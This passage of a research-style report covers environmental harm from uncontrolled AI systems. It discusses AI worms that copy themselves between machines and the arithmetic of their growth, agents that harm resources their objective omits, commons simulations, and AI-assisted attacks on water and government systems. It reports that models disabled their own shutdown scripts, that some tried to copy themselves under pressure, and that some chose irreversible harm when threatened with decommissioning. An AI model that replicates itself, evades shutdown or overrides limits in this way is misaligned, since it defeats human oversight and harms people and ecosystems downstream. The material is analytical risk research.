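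A copy without a model becomes useless when the machine running the model for it goes offline. Guan and colleagues designed the worm to switch to another machine with a graphics card when that happened, so defenders would have to find all of those machines to stop the worm. But a network with only five such machines is easier to clean than one where every infected machine can run a model.

### When copies outnumber removals

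A population of copies grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it. Let *q* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *n* the average number of attempts a copy makes before removal. The condition for growth is *q* × *n* > 1. At the 33% that Air and colleagues measured for Qwen3.6-27B, each copy needs more than 3 attempts. If the rate against patched machines were 1%, each copy would need more than 100. (The 1% is an illustration, since neither experiment tested patched machines.)

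Crawley and Tanaka derive a more general version. In each period, every one of *N* agents makes one attempt to add others. An attempt succeeds with probability *q*, a success adds *κ* agents on average, and a fraction *μ* of the existing agents disappears. The expected change in one period is *N*(*κq* − *μ*), so the population grows when *q* exceeds *μ*/*κ*. If each success adds one agent, *κ* is 1 and the population grows when *q* exceeds *μ*. This matches the simpler condition, because an agent that faces a chance *μ* of removal in each period makes 1/*μ* attempts on average.

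Air and colleagues report that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. A copy that made one attempt an hour for 10 days would make 240 attempts, so even a 1% success rate would produce an average of 2.4 new copies. This estimate is too high because it assumes an endless supply of suitable machines and treats the number of attempts as independent of the success rate. A copy that fails 99 times is more likely to set off an alarm than one that succeeds on its third attempt.

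If each copy makes 0.5 new copies on average, a single original leads to an average of two copies in total, including itself. At 0.9, the average total is ten. Even above the threshold of one new copy per copy, growth is not certain. If each copy makes two on average and removal is equally likely at any moment, a population that starts with one copy has a 50% chance of dying out. An outbreak is therefore much easier to stop when there are only a few copies.

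Guan and colleagues' worm exceeded the threshold because nobody was removing it. But its growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed, so each copy added fewer machines as the population grew. Easy targets were running out, and the shared pool may also have held the copies back, because it could handle only about ten queries at a time for each run. The worm took about five days to reach half the network.

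Cooperation could change the condition. Crawley and Tanaka consider agents that make one joint attempt in each period, where a success adds agents in proportion to the size of the group. A bigger group can explore more ways in, so it succeeds more often, although each extra agent helps less than the last. The population can then have a critical size, below which it shrinks and above which it grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone.

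Suppose an agent working alone succeeds 1% of the time and every doubling of the group cuts its failure rate by 1%. The group loses 5% of its members each period, and a success doubles its size. A group of 10 succeeds 4.3% of the time and shrinks, while a group of 20 succeeds 5.2% of the time and grows. The threshold is about 17 agents, so a safety test with 10 agents would miss the danger.

Crawley and Tanaka offer their toy model as an aid to thinking, not a source of predictions. It assumes that an agent in a large group is no more likely to be caught than an agent in a small one, which is doubtful. If the model is roughly right, a small actor who releases one agent is less dangerous than a large company that loses track of a thousand, because the single agent would first have to grow past the threshold by itself.

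### What the laboratory conditions left out

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, described many of Palisade's test environments as "like soft jelly". Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that he thought the work was valuable and probably the first demonstration of its kind, but that he expected much less alarming results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. He also said that ordinary malware has copied itself for decades.

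Neither experiment included the defences that a well-run company would have. Every machine in Guan and colleagues' network had at least one flaw, none had security software, and every machine could reach every other. Many companies divide their networks into segments, so that an intruder who takes over a receptionist's computer can't reach the machines that control production. Segmentation affects both parts of the growth condition, because it leaves fewer targets and forces the intruder to take more risks to reach new ones. Guan and colleagues also chose not to give their worm ways of hiding, so the tests don't show how it would have fared with them.

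O'Reilly's other objection was that sending 100 gigabytes (GB) through a company's network after every break-in would be very conspicuous. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 GB, which would need at least 16 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second. Air and colleagues reply that transfers of this size are routine for organisations that work with AI, and that their agents used several different methods, which would make a single detection rule less effective. The reply is reasonable for an AI company, but transfers of this size would not be routine on a dairy's office network.

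Hardware is a further obstacle. Guan and colleagues estimate that NVIDIA shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre graphics cards in four years, most of them large enough to run their model. But a worm can use only the ones it can reach and break into. Air and colleagues, who gave their agent its target's address, think that finding vulnerable servers with suitable cards would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

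A smaller model would avoid much of this difficulty. A model with 9 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits per parameter, takes up about 4.5 GB, roughly the size of a film. Anthropic studied whether small models could spread through household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes, which are often badly secured. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*, a model of this size ran on eight of the nine types of hardware Anthropic tried.

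Small models are also less capable. In Anthropic's study, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models did complete it, in simplified tests with some of the security removed. But GLM-5.2 is much too large to run on a device like an oven. For now, the models that can copy themselves most reliably can run on the fewest devices.

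Both the Palisade experiment and Guan and colleagues' worm also depended on people who wanted the system to spread. Air and colleagues measured only the ability to replicate, not the tendency to try, but they report that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. In other researchers' experiments, models did try in particular circumstances. In one study, more than half of the models attempted to copy themselves when they had access to a group of servers and were under pressure to keep a service running, which is close to the dairy agent's situation after the power cut. Someone who releases a system deliberately can tell it to spread, so the absence of spontaneous attempts in AISI's tests is reassuring mainly about accidents.

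### Whether the trend matters more than the level

The researchers answer most of these objections by saying that the results are improving quickly. Air and colleagues stress that success rose from 6% with Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6 in less than a year, and they expect open-weight models to follow. Guan and colleagues attribute their worm's failures mostly to badly written code, which better models should correct. Anthropic projected in October 2026 that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year if they kept improving at their past rate. It added that versions carrying their own weights would follow soon after, so the first ones would apparently depend on a model running elsewhere.

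In Palisade's tests, Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs and Opus 4.6 in 35 of 36, so the newer model was no better at breaking in. It improved only at the later steps of moving the weights and getting the installed model to work. Opus 4 got the weights onto the target in only 8 runs, while Opus 4.6 did so in all 35 that reached that stage. The trend is therefore good evidence that installing a model is ceasing to be an obstacle. It provides little evidence on whether agents are getting better at entering a well-defended network or staying hidden there, which were O'Reilly's main doubts.

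Kimi K3's one complete attack on a simulated company doesn't settle those doubts, because that network had no defenders either. Nobody has published a success rate for self-replication against monitored and patched machines, so we don't know whether *q* × *n* would be above or below 1 there. According to Financial Express, Anthropic says no fully autonomous replicator exists today.

Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for self-replication as speculative, but they did not include the Palisade experiment or Guan and colleagues' worm. Adding them would probably raise the rating to "weakly plausible" but no higher, because both took place on artificial networks. The largest developers have given self-replication less weight in their own rules. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic has removed autonomous replication from the abilities that trigger its ASL-3 safeguards, a set of stricter precautions,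 and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category, where it no longer affects releases.

The level may already be high enough for badly maintained machines. Guan and colleagues included three machines with flaws that became public only in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts when it was given published descriptions of the flaws. A large company might fix such a flaw within days, which would push *q* down towards the 1% in the example. The office computer of a village waterworks may go without the fix for a year, and nobody there is likely to be monitoring for break-in attempts.

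## Why an AI system harms what its objective leaves out

An uncontrolled system on a rented server may do no harm beyond running up a bill. To damage a river, it has to change something the river depends on. The dairy contractors' agent did this while trying to save electricity, an ordinary goal that didn't take the river into account. The fish died as a side effect, which is a change to the world that is neither part of a system's objective nor penalised by it.

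Most side effects are harmless. They become serious when what the objective rewards and what it omits depend on the same limited resource, because the system can raise its score by taking that resource away from what the objective omits. The dairy agent, for example, lowered the bill by giving the tanks less air.

### A worked example

Suppose a factory divides ten units of effort between output, *x*, and clean water, *y*, so that *x* + *y* = 10. The true value to people is √*x* + √*y*, so each extra unit of either one adds less than the unit before it. An AI system controls the split, but its score counts only *x*. The last column of the table uses logarithms instead of square roots, making the true value ln *x* + ln *y*.

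| Output *x* (the system's score) | Clean water *y* | True value, square roots | True value, logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 | 3.04 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 | 3.04 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 3.26 | −2.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | Falls without limit as *y* nears 0 |

If the factory starts at *x* = 3, the system at first makes people better off. The gain peaks at *x* = 5 and is gone by *x* = 7, after which people would have been better off without the system. The last unit does the most net harm, adding 0.16 of value in output while destroying 1.00 in clean water. The score rises at every step, so an operator who looks only at output sees steady improvement.

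With square roots, the loss stops at 3.16, but with logarithms it grows without limit, because true value falls by about 2.3 each time *y* shrinks to a tenth of what it was. Logarithms better describe the value of something people cannot do without, such as a village's only well.

### The general result

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version. In its model, people value *L* attributes of the world, but the system's objective includes only *J* of them (*J* < *L*). More of any attribute is better, but a physical limit forces trade-offs between them. The system keeps raising its objective as far as it can, and nobody changes the objective along the way.

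Their first theorem is that if the system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the system could give up a little of it, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so it would not have settled.

A minimum may still be tolerable, but the second theorem gives two conditions under which the system eventually pushes true value below any given level. The first is that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which typically holds when returns diminish. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. The logarithmic factory meets both conditions, but the square-root factory fails the second because effort on clean water cannot go below zero. If people valued output and water at constant rates, say 2*x*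 + *y*, the first condition would fail too, and draining the water would do no net harm.

The theorem holds whatever method the system uses to optimise, and it does not assume malice. But it does assume that the system can convert any attribute into any other and that it never stops optimising. The dairy agent could lower the bill by letting the oxygen in a tank fall, but it had no way to lower it by damaging a distant forest. The harm to a river's fish is also limited, because it can't get worse once they are all dead. The theorem is therefore better evidence that a system will tend to harm what its objective leaves out than of how much damage to expect.

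Including the right goal in the objective does not always help, either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses what happens when an objective also rewards a step towards the goal, even slightly. In its main example, the system collects that reward indefinitely and never reaches the goal. If the contractors had rewarded their agent for running the blowers, as a stand-in for clean effluent, it might have run them even when the tank was empty.

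The environment is likely to be among the things left out. *Position* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) cites reviews in which only 16–26% of AI ethics guidelines explicitly addressed non-human life, environmental sustainability or ecological systems. Even AI projects about the environment rely heavily on satellite images and neglect soil health and interactions between species, which are harder to observe. A small dairy, for example, gets a monthly electricity bill but probably no measurements of the oxygen in the river.

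### Shared resources in simulations

When several agents draw on one resource, each agent's objective may leave out the others. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a simulation called GovSim. Five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, see what the others took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock drops below 5 tons, the fishery collapses for good. In two other versions with the same arithmetic, shepherds share a pasture and factory owners pollute a river.

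Together the agents can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, indefinitely. If each takes 12, the lake starts the second month with 80 tons and the third with 40, and the agents empty it that month. They catch 160 tons in total, when they could have caught 600 over a year.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models from 2024 and earlier. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53% of its runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47%, and the best open-weight model, Qwen-110B, in 20%. Most of the smaller models exhausted the resource in the first month.

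These agents were more short-sighted than greedy, since they ruined a resource they needed themselves. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to an inability to work out the long-term effects of a catch. Survival improved when the prompt described what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. Because agents in GovSim need the fish in the long term, a more capable agent should do less damage there, not more as in the factory example. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that an agent protects a river whose fish matter only to people downstream.

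One experiment more closely resembles the problem of reckless operators. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a pattern before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch per agent fell by almost half. In one successful run, the other four persuaded the newcomer to take less.

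Later studies changed the rules, so their scores are not comparable with those from 2024. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) ran newer models in a modified GovSim. In one version of the game, the simulation lasted 10.8 rounds on average with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 10.2 with GPT-5.4 Mini, but only 2.8 with Qwen 3.5 Flash. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) did not let the agents talk. The total gain was 207 when each agent tried to predict the others and 400 when each worked out a fair division from its role and the shared situation. This suggests that much of the failure comes from poor coordination, which better instructions can reduce.

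More capable models do not always cooperate better. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which agents could pay to punish those who contributed too little to a common fund. Models built for step-by-step reasoning avoided paying to punish and took advantage of others more often.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) is the closest of these studies to the omitted-variable problem. Four agents each had to keep their own electricity service running and could draw on a shared reserve that refilled itself, but nobody told them to preserve it. The study reports that they drew too much and defeated their own purpose. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which several companies' energy-trading agents draw too much from a reservoir, though each acts sensibly for its own company.

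### Whether common sense prevents the damage

Language models differ greatly from the optimiser in the theorem. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which includes the fact that fish need oxygen, and they often stop when a task looks finished instead of continuing to maximise the objective. A person told to cut an electricity bill would not need a separate instruction to avoid harming the river, and perhaps a language model would not need one either.

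Models' answers to direct questions about the environment support this view. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on environmental questions in seven areas: direct pollution, recycling fraud, overexploitation of resources, habitat destruction, biodiversity loss, poor environmental decisions and AI's own footprint. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was harmful. Asked directly, 19 of the 22 models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time. The scores imply only 20 questions per area, so one harmful answer moves an area's score by five percentage points.

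The researchers then added jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model drop its trained refusals. Half of the models now gave harmful answers at least 10% of the time. The paper describes several models as exceeding 50% in more than one area, but in its results only DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale does. Tong and colleagues also report a separate test of models acting as agents in settings such as operating systems and databases, and count how often the models caused side effects such as unauthorised operations or excessive use of resources. The table compares six models.

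| Model | Harmful environmental answers, asked directly | The same, with jailbreaks | Side effects in agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 0% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.7% | 10.0% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.0% | 1.4% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0% | 10.4% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.7% | 32.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.4% | 58.8% | 30.0% |

Llama 3.3 almost never recommended environmental harm when asked directly, yet it failed half of the agent tests. The direct questions and the agent tests cover different subjects, so the gap is only suggestive. Still, an operator who asks a model about rivers before connecting it to a pump learns rather little about how it will run the pump.

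Pressure to meet a target seems to matter more than knowledge. In *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang (2026) gave models operational decisions in which one option did irreversible harm for a short-term gain. They raised the pressure in six steps, which began with neutral wording, moved on to a single performance measure and a threat to decommission the model, and ended with an instruction to ignore side effects. Their starting model was a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, which could run on a single consumer graphics card. It chose the irreversible option about 25% of the time, averaged over the six steps, and 64–77% of the time in what the paper calls tail scenarios.

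An operator's standing instructions could make this much worse. When Northen and Wang told the same model to talk warmly about sustainability but base its decisions on the near-term business figure, its average rose from 25% to 97%. Without those instructions, extra training on a small collection of documents about the shared welfare of people, nature and AI lowered the average to between 0.4% and 8.6%. The best of the retrained models stayed at about 7% even with the instructions. Oddly, the most heavily trained of the three was the least robust.

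Northen and Wang work for the company that made the retrained models. In most of their tests, the model had to commit to an answer within 16 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. They also surveyed 21 current models and found that the best ones failed too rarely for the test to distinguish between them. So the objection is probably right about the best models in ordinary conditions. It is weaker for a small open model whose operator has given it a single number to improve, and weaker still if the operator has removed its refusals.

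The maximising can also happen in a program that calls the model, rather than in the model itself. An operator can write a short program that gets new blower settings from a model every night and keeps whichever setting gave the lowest bill. Each suggestion might be moderate and sensible. The program would still push the blowers lower week after week, because it compares only bills, and the model would have no information about the river.

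### Technical remedies and their cost to a small operator

One remedy is to stop the system from changing anything its objective omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if every omitted attribute stays at its starting value, and the objective values the others correctly, any rise in the system's score is a real gain. In the factory, this would hold clean water at 7 units, which is safe but rules out the useful move to 5. The remedy is hard to apply in practice because the list of things to protect is long and nobody knows all of it.

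A softer version subtracts a penalty for disturbing the world. Some researchers have proposed measuring the disturbance against how the world would probably have been without the system, so that nobody has to write the list. The result then depends heavily on the size of the penalty. If the factory's system loses 0.9 points for each unit of clean water it takes, it takes all the water, because each unit adds one point of output. If it loses 1.1 points, it takes none. A penalty per unit that rose with the damage could stop the system at the best split, but whoever set the penalty would already have to know what that split was.

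In the factory example, anyone who switches the system off before output passes 7 units still gains overall. But the operator needs to measure the water separately to know when to stop, because the score doesn't show when output has passed 5 or 7 units. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that if people know nothing about how the system will raise its score, it is safest to switch it off immediately, since it might destroy a great deal of something the objective omits for a tiny gain in score.

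The prospects improve if the system takes from omitted attributes only what it can use for its objective. People can then check the world at regular intervals and put whatever currently matters most into the objective. In the factory, they would let the system raise output to 5 units and then stop it, because at that point an extra unit of water becomes worth as much as an extra unit of output. In theory, combining these checks with protection for everything outside the current objective leads to the best possible outcome. This requires the system to change the world more slowly than people can react and not to interfere with their ability to correct it. The models that disabled their own shutdown scripts in tests would not have met the second requirement.

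A small operator has reasons to skip every one of these remedies. Most require measuring what is at risk, and the dairy contractors would have had to buy an oxygen probe, maintain it and pay somebody to read it. An agent that asks before each important change uses up the time it was supposed to save, which is presumably why MJ Rathbun's operator told it to answer people itself. Most of the benefit also goes to people downstream rather than the operator. Competition is another reason, because a competitor's agent may take whatever water the operator's agent leaves in a shared reservoir. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that the rules all the users share must enforce such limits on use.

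The simplest useful precaution is probably a fixed limit on a single setting, such as a minimum blower speed set in the dairy's control panel, where the agent cannot change it. This requires no theory of what people value, and it would have kept the fish alive. But a limit protects only what someone thought to protect, so an agent that could no longer slow the blowers might instead look for savings in the pumps that return bacteria to the tank.

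## Physical routes from a computer system to environmental damage

Software can harm a river only through something physical, such as a blower, a valve or a person who follows its instructions. The dairy contractors, who are fictional, supplied that physical link themselves. A limited search of incident databases and press reports found no confirmed case in which an uncontrolled AI system damaged the environment, though some cases may have gone unreported or unrecognised.

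Four routes seem possible: industrial and water systems, the spread of living organisms, unauthorised projects to alter the environment, and an AI system's own use of electricity. People have affected the environment in all four ways without AI, so there are precedents for how much harm each can do. There is less evidence about AI itself, and most of it concerns the first route.

### Incident records and research

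The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* scores reports from the AI Incident Database by type of harm and by severity, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Only one incident has scored above 1 for direct environmental damage, and the tracker's notes on severity do not name it.

The tracker covers 1,600 AI incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* Members of the public and specialists voluntarily submit the reports, a language model classifies them, and nobody has yet checked the classifications systematically. The low count of environmental incidents could mean that such damage is rare, or that few people link events such as fish kills to a computer program.

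Newer reports have the same gap. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 into ten themes, none of them environmental. Fraud is the largest, with 27 incidents. Another 18 involve machines in the physical world, mostly driverless cars. Among the incidents closest to water pollution is one in which a driverless taxi reportedly entered a flooded road in San Antonio and ended up in a waterway. Atherton warns that the size of each group partly reflects what the editors chose to research. Several incidents involving AI agents in late July came too late to be included.

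The incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an environmental label. One entry with that label covers a forecast of ordinary resource use. The water that German data centres use for cooling could double to 27 billion litres a year by 2030, according to a study commissioned by Greenpeace.

Research on AI and the environment has a similar emphasis. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) goes beyond the energy and water that data centres use and considers what happens when whole industries come to depend on AI. One mechanism it describes is the rebound effect, in which a more efficient process becomes cheaper and people use it more, cancelling some or all of the saving. If AI made it cheaper to find oil, for example, companies might extract more. The paper mentions that unpredictable models can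 also bring new risks, which is closer to the dairy case, but it mainly covers systems that do what their owners want.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks over the next five years. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Environmental harm was one of five risks that the experts thought had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, even with practical precautions.

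The environmental harm in that result is harm from developing and operating AI, for instance through the electricity data centres use. Saeri and colleagues took this definition, along with their 24 risks, from an earlier review by Slattery and colleagues. An agent that copied itself to other machines and contaminated a river would fit better under another of the 24, "dangerous capabilities", so the result is not a forecast of such incidents. The survey's severity scale also does not directly include harm to animals, so it would count dead fish mainly as a financial loss. Saeri and colleagues add that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not measured frequencies.

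Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, reviewed 167 papers and argue that a focus on speculative catastrophes has drawn attention away from documented harms, including the extraction of natural resources. This criticism has some force here, because people can measure the water a data centre uses but can still only infer the damage an uncontrolled system might do. It is a weaker argument against inexpensive precautions such as a minimum blower speed, which would also protect the river from a tired operator's mistakes.

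### Industrial and water systems

In early 2000, Vitek Boden sent false commands to the control system for sewage pumps in Maroochy, a coastal district of Queensland, Australia, causing the pumps to fail. He had worked for the company that installed the system, which was new, and engineers at first suspected it was faulty. He released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel before the police caught him in April, and he went to prison for two years. In their 2008 case study of the attack, Abrams and Weiss quote an environmental official who said that marine life died and the water of a creek turned black.

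In April 2025, someone took control of a valve at a small dam on Risevatnet, a lake in western Norway, and opened it fully. About 497 extra litres a second flowed out for some four hours before anyone noticed. The total was about 7.2 million litres, nine times the volume at Maroochy, but it did no known harm, since the water was clean and the riverbed could carry far more. Norway's security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers.

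The contents of a tank matter more than its size, and chemical stores are more dangerous than sewage pumps. In 1986, water used to fight a fire at a warehouse of the Swiss company Sandoz, near Basel, washed tonnes of pesticides into the Rhine. It was one of Europe's worst river accidents, and eels died along roughly 400 kilometres of the river. No computer caused it, but a control system at a badly protected chemical store could in principle release a comparable amount. An attack on a power grid can also damage the environment indirectly. During the blackout of August 2003, pumps in New York and Cleveland lost power and untreated sewage ran into the surrounding waters.

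#### What has held attackers back

Attempts to attack industrial equipment are common but rarely cause serious damage. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that most attackers don't understand the machinery. It draws on the security company Kaspersky's review of about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, only a handful of which reached any machines.

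The most and least damaging cases both involved Israeli targets. At a food producer, an intruder who evidently understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors by flooding them with liquid carbon dioxide, and engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. The malware ZionSiphon was meant to raise chlorine levels and pressure at water treatment and desalination plants, but a programming error makes it delete itself first, and its makers had not finished the part that would have done the damage.

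Many controllers are reachable from the internet, so gaining access is often the easier part of an attack. Between September and November 2025, the network company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests for readings from industrial equipment, sent to 14,426 addresses in 70 countries. Attempts to change a setting came from a single machine. Poland's domestic intelligence agency reported that intruders broke into water treatment facilities in several towns during 2025 and in some cases reached the control systems, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign*. The account doesn't mention AI in the Polish attacks.

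Another group, which American agencies believe has links to Iran, has been breaking into controllers at water, energy and government sites in the United States since at least March 2026. According to Help Net Security, it altered the figures on some operators' screens. Such tampering would also make human supervision of an AI agent less reliable, because a person who sees false readings may approve the wrong action when the agent proposes it.

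#### What AI has added so far

Attackers who lack technical knowledge might get it from an AI model trained on the relevant manuals. The best evidence comes from Monterrey in Mexico, where an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the municipal water and drainage utility in January 2026. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's models to process the stolen data. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, reports that the attacker had shown no interest in the utility's machinery. Claude found a server that linked the office network to the control systems, identified its function and singled it out as an important target. The attempt to get in failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the equipment.

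Readers of this case disagree about how much it changes. Help Net Security thinks that Claude supplied the very ingredient that has kept such attacks rare. Dragos is more restrained. It found nothing new in the methods and says that current models do not give attackers novel abilities against industrial systems, though they make those systems more visible to somebody already inside the office network. Claude picked out the link to the control systems within hours of the break-in, and Dragos says that doing this by hand usually takes considerably longer. Dragos is probably nearer the truth. Recognising a gateway on a network is a much smaller piece of knowledge than recognising which setting will wreck a compressor, and the case provides no evidence about the second. (Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, which is also what it recommends, but an interest of that sort would tempt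 it to exaggerate the danger.)

A later warning suggests wider use of AI by hackers. The OECD's *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that American agencies warned of hackers using AI-written scripts to attack a common type of Siemens controller in the energy, water and manufacturing industries. A machine wrote the OECD's entry, and its summary describes attacks "risking" disruption and damage, while its explanation describes the harm as having already happened. The entry names no plant and describes no specific effect, so the safer reading is that the attacks were real but their physical results are unknown.

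In July 2026, AI agents carried out much of an attack on Taiwan's government. Dream, an Israeli security company, reconstructed four days of activity from an online archive of nearly 1,400 files that the attackers had left exposed. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) cites a count of at least 85 compromised government accounts and more than 2,500 stolen personnel records. The agents then targeted the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

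CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* quotes Dream as saying only that the agents scanned these organisations for weaknesses. Access to personnel records is not control of physical equipment such as a cooling pump, and none of the reports describes a successful entry into an energy company's control system or any effect on a power station.

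Accounts also differ on how independently the agents worked. Dream calls the attack "near-autonomous" and says the agents could adapt partway through without a human. Taiwan's digital ministry describes a mix of manual hacking and agents such as OpenClaw, and says the affected bodies have dealt with the incident. The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July* quotes Cris Thomas, a security researcher, who points out that a capable person still had to pick the targets and set the objective. Dream declined to show its data to Reuters, so outsiders cannot settle the question. On either account this was misuse rather than loss of control, since the agents apparently did what the attackers wanted. For small actors, the tools may matter more than the degree of autonomy. According to CyberScoop, the attackers used open-source models and two free agent programs,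 although Dream stresses that making them work together took real skill.

Controlled tests of AI on industrial equipment are scarce. In addition to its simulated company network, AISI has a seven-step simulation of an attack on an industrial control system. In results from March 2026, the best models tested completed fewer than two steps on average. Newer models are far better at hacking in general, so that score is probably out of date.

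#### Accidents need less knowledge than attacks

All of these cases are attacks. Unlike a careless operator, an attacker has to gain access and find a setting that does harm. The dairy contractors gave the agent access by connecting it themselves. A compressor is built to survive most settings, so the attacker at the food plant had to know its weak point. But wastewater pollutes unless a machine keeps treating it, so an agent that turns equipment down to save money will tend to do harm even if it has no information about rivers. A shortage of expertise among saboteurs has protected factories, but it gives much less protection against an agent with legitimate access and a badly chosen goal.

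The remaining safeguards are hardware. A float switch that starts a pump when a tank is nearly full works no matter what the agent does, unless it is wired through the controller the agent is using. A wall around a chemical tank holds a spill even if every valve opens. Small sites often lack these safeguards, but they also tend to have less to spill, and many still have valves that must be turned by hand.

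### Living organisms

In 1997, a few people in New Zealand overruled a national decision to keep out a virus, and nobody could reverse what they had done. Farmers there had too many rabbits, and by the 1990s they wanted the government to import the virus that causes rabbit haemorrhagic disease. Officials refused in July 1997. The following month the virus turned up on farms in Central Otago because somebody had smuggled it in, and farmers deliberately spread it further. The government tried to contain the outbreak, but gave up within weeks and made it legal to use the virus.

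They did not get quite what they wanted either, because many rabbits survived and became immune. New Zealand released another strain in 2018. The virus appears to have done only modest damage to native wildlife there, since it infects European rabbits and New Zealand has no native rabbits. In Spain and Portugal, where European rabbits are native, the same disease has been an ecological disaster, killing much of the prey of the Iberian lynx and the Spanish imperial eagle, both already rare.

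Containment can fail even when those responsible have ample resources and official permission. In 1995, Australian government scientists were testing the virus in quarantine on Wardang Island, off South Australia, when it escaped to the mainland, probably carried by insects.

#### What AI adds in a laboratory

A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested part of the common fear that AI will teach novices to make dangerous organisms. Over the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted harmless tasks that stand in for the stages of producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

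These percentages represent four of 77 people with AI and five of 76 without. With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13% with AI and from 3% to 14% without, so the trial can't rule out that AI moderately helped or moderately hindered people. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, meaning no effect.

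The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn ordinary people into virologists in a few weeks. It did not cover people who already have some training, and it is poor evidence about late-2026 models, which nobody has tested in a published trial of this kind. It also measured whether AI helps a person who wants to succeed. An uncontrolled system would first have to find such a person or pay a commercial laboratory to do the work, and suppliers that screen DNA orders might refuse to fill them.

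#### Ordinary trade as a route

People have seldom needed a laboratory to cause environmental damage with living things. The farmers in Otago used a virus that already existed, and Austin's rabbits came by ship. In 1984, a patch of about one square metre of *Caulerpa taxifolia*, a tropical seaweed popular in aquariums, appeared in the sea below Monaco's oceanographic museum. The seaweed later covered thousands of hectares of Mediterranean seabed.

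An AI agent could contribute to an accident of this kind without any skill in biology. Suppose the owner of a pond-supply shop lets an agent handle the ordering and tells it to lower costs. The agent finds a foreign seller whose floating plants are cheap because they grow very fast. Customers put them in their ponds, and the first flood carries them into a lake. Nobody has disobeyed an instruction, and the agent has used only a payment account. People still have to pack, post and plant the orders, but they don't have to know that anything is wrong.

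Customs inspectors may stop the parcel, as they might if a human had ordered it, and most imported plants die or stay where people put them. The agent makes an old and serious problem slightly worse by ordering more plants, faster, and without an owner who might have recognised the plant's name.

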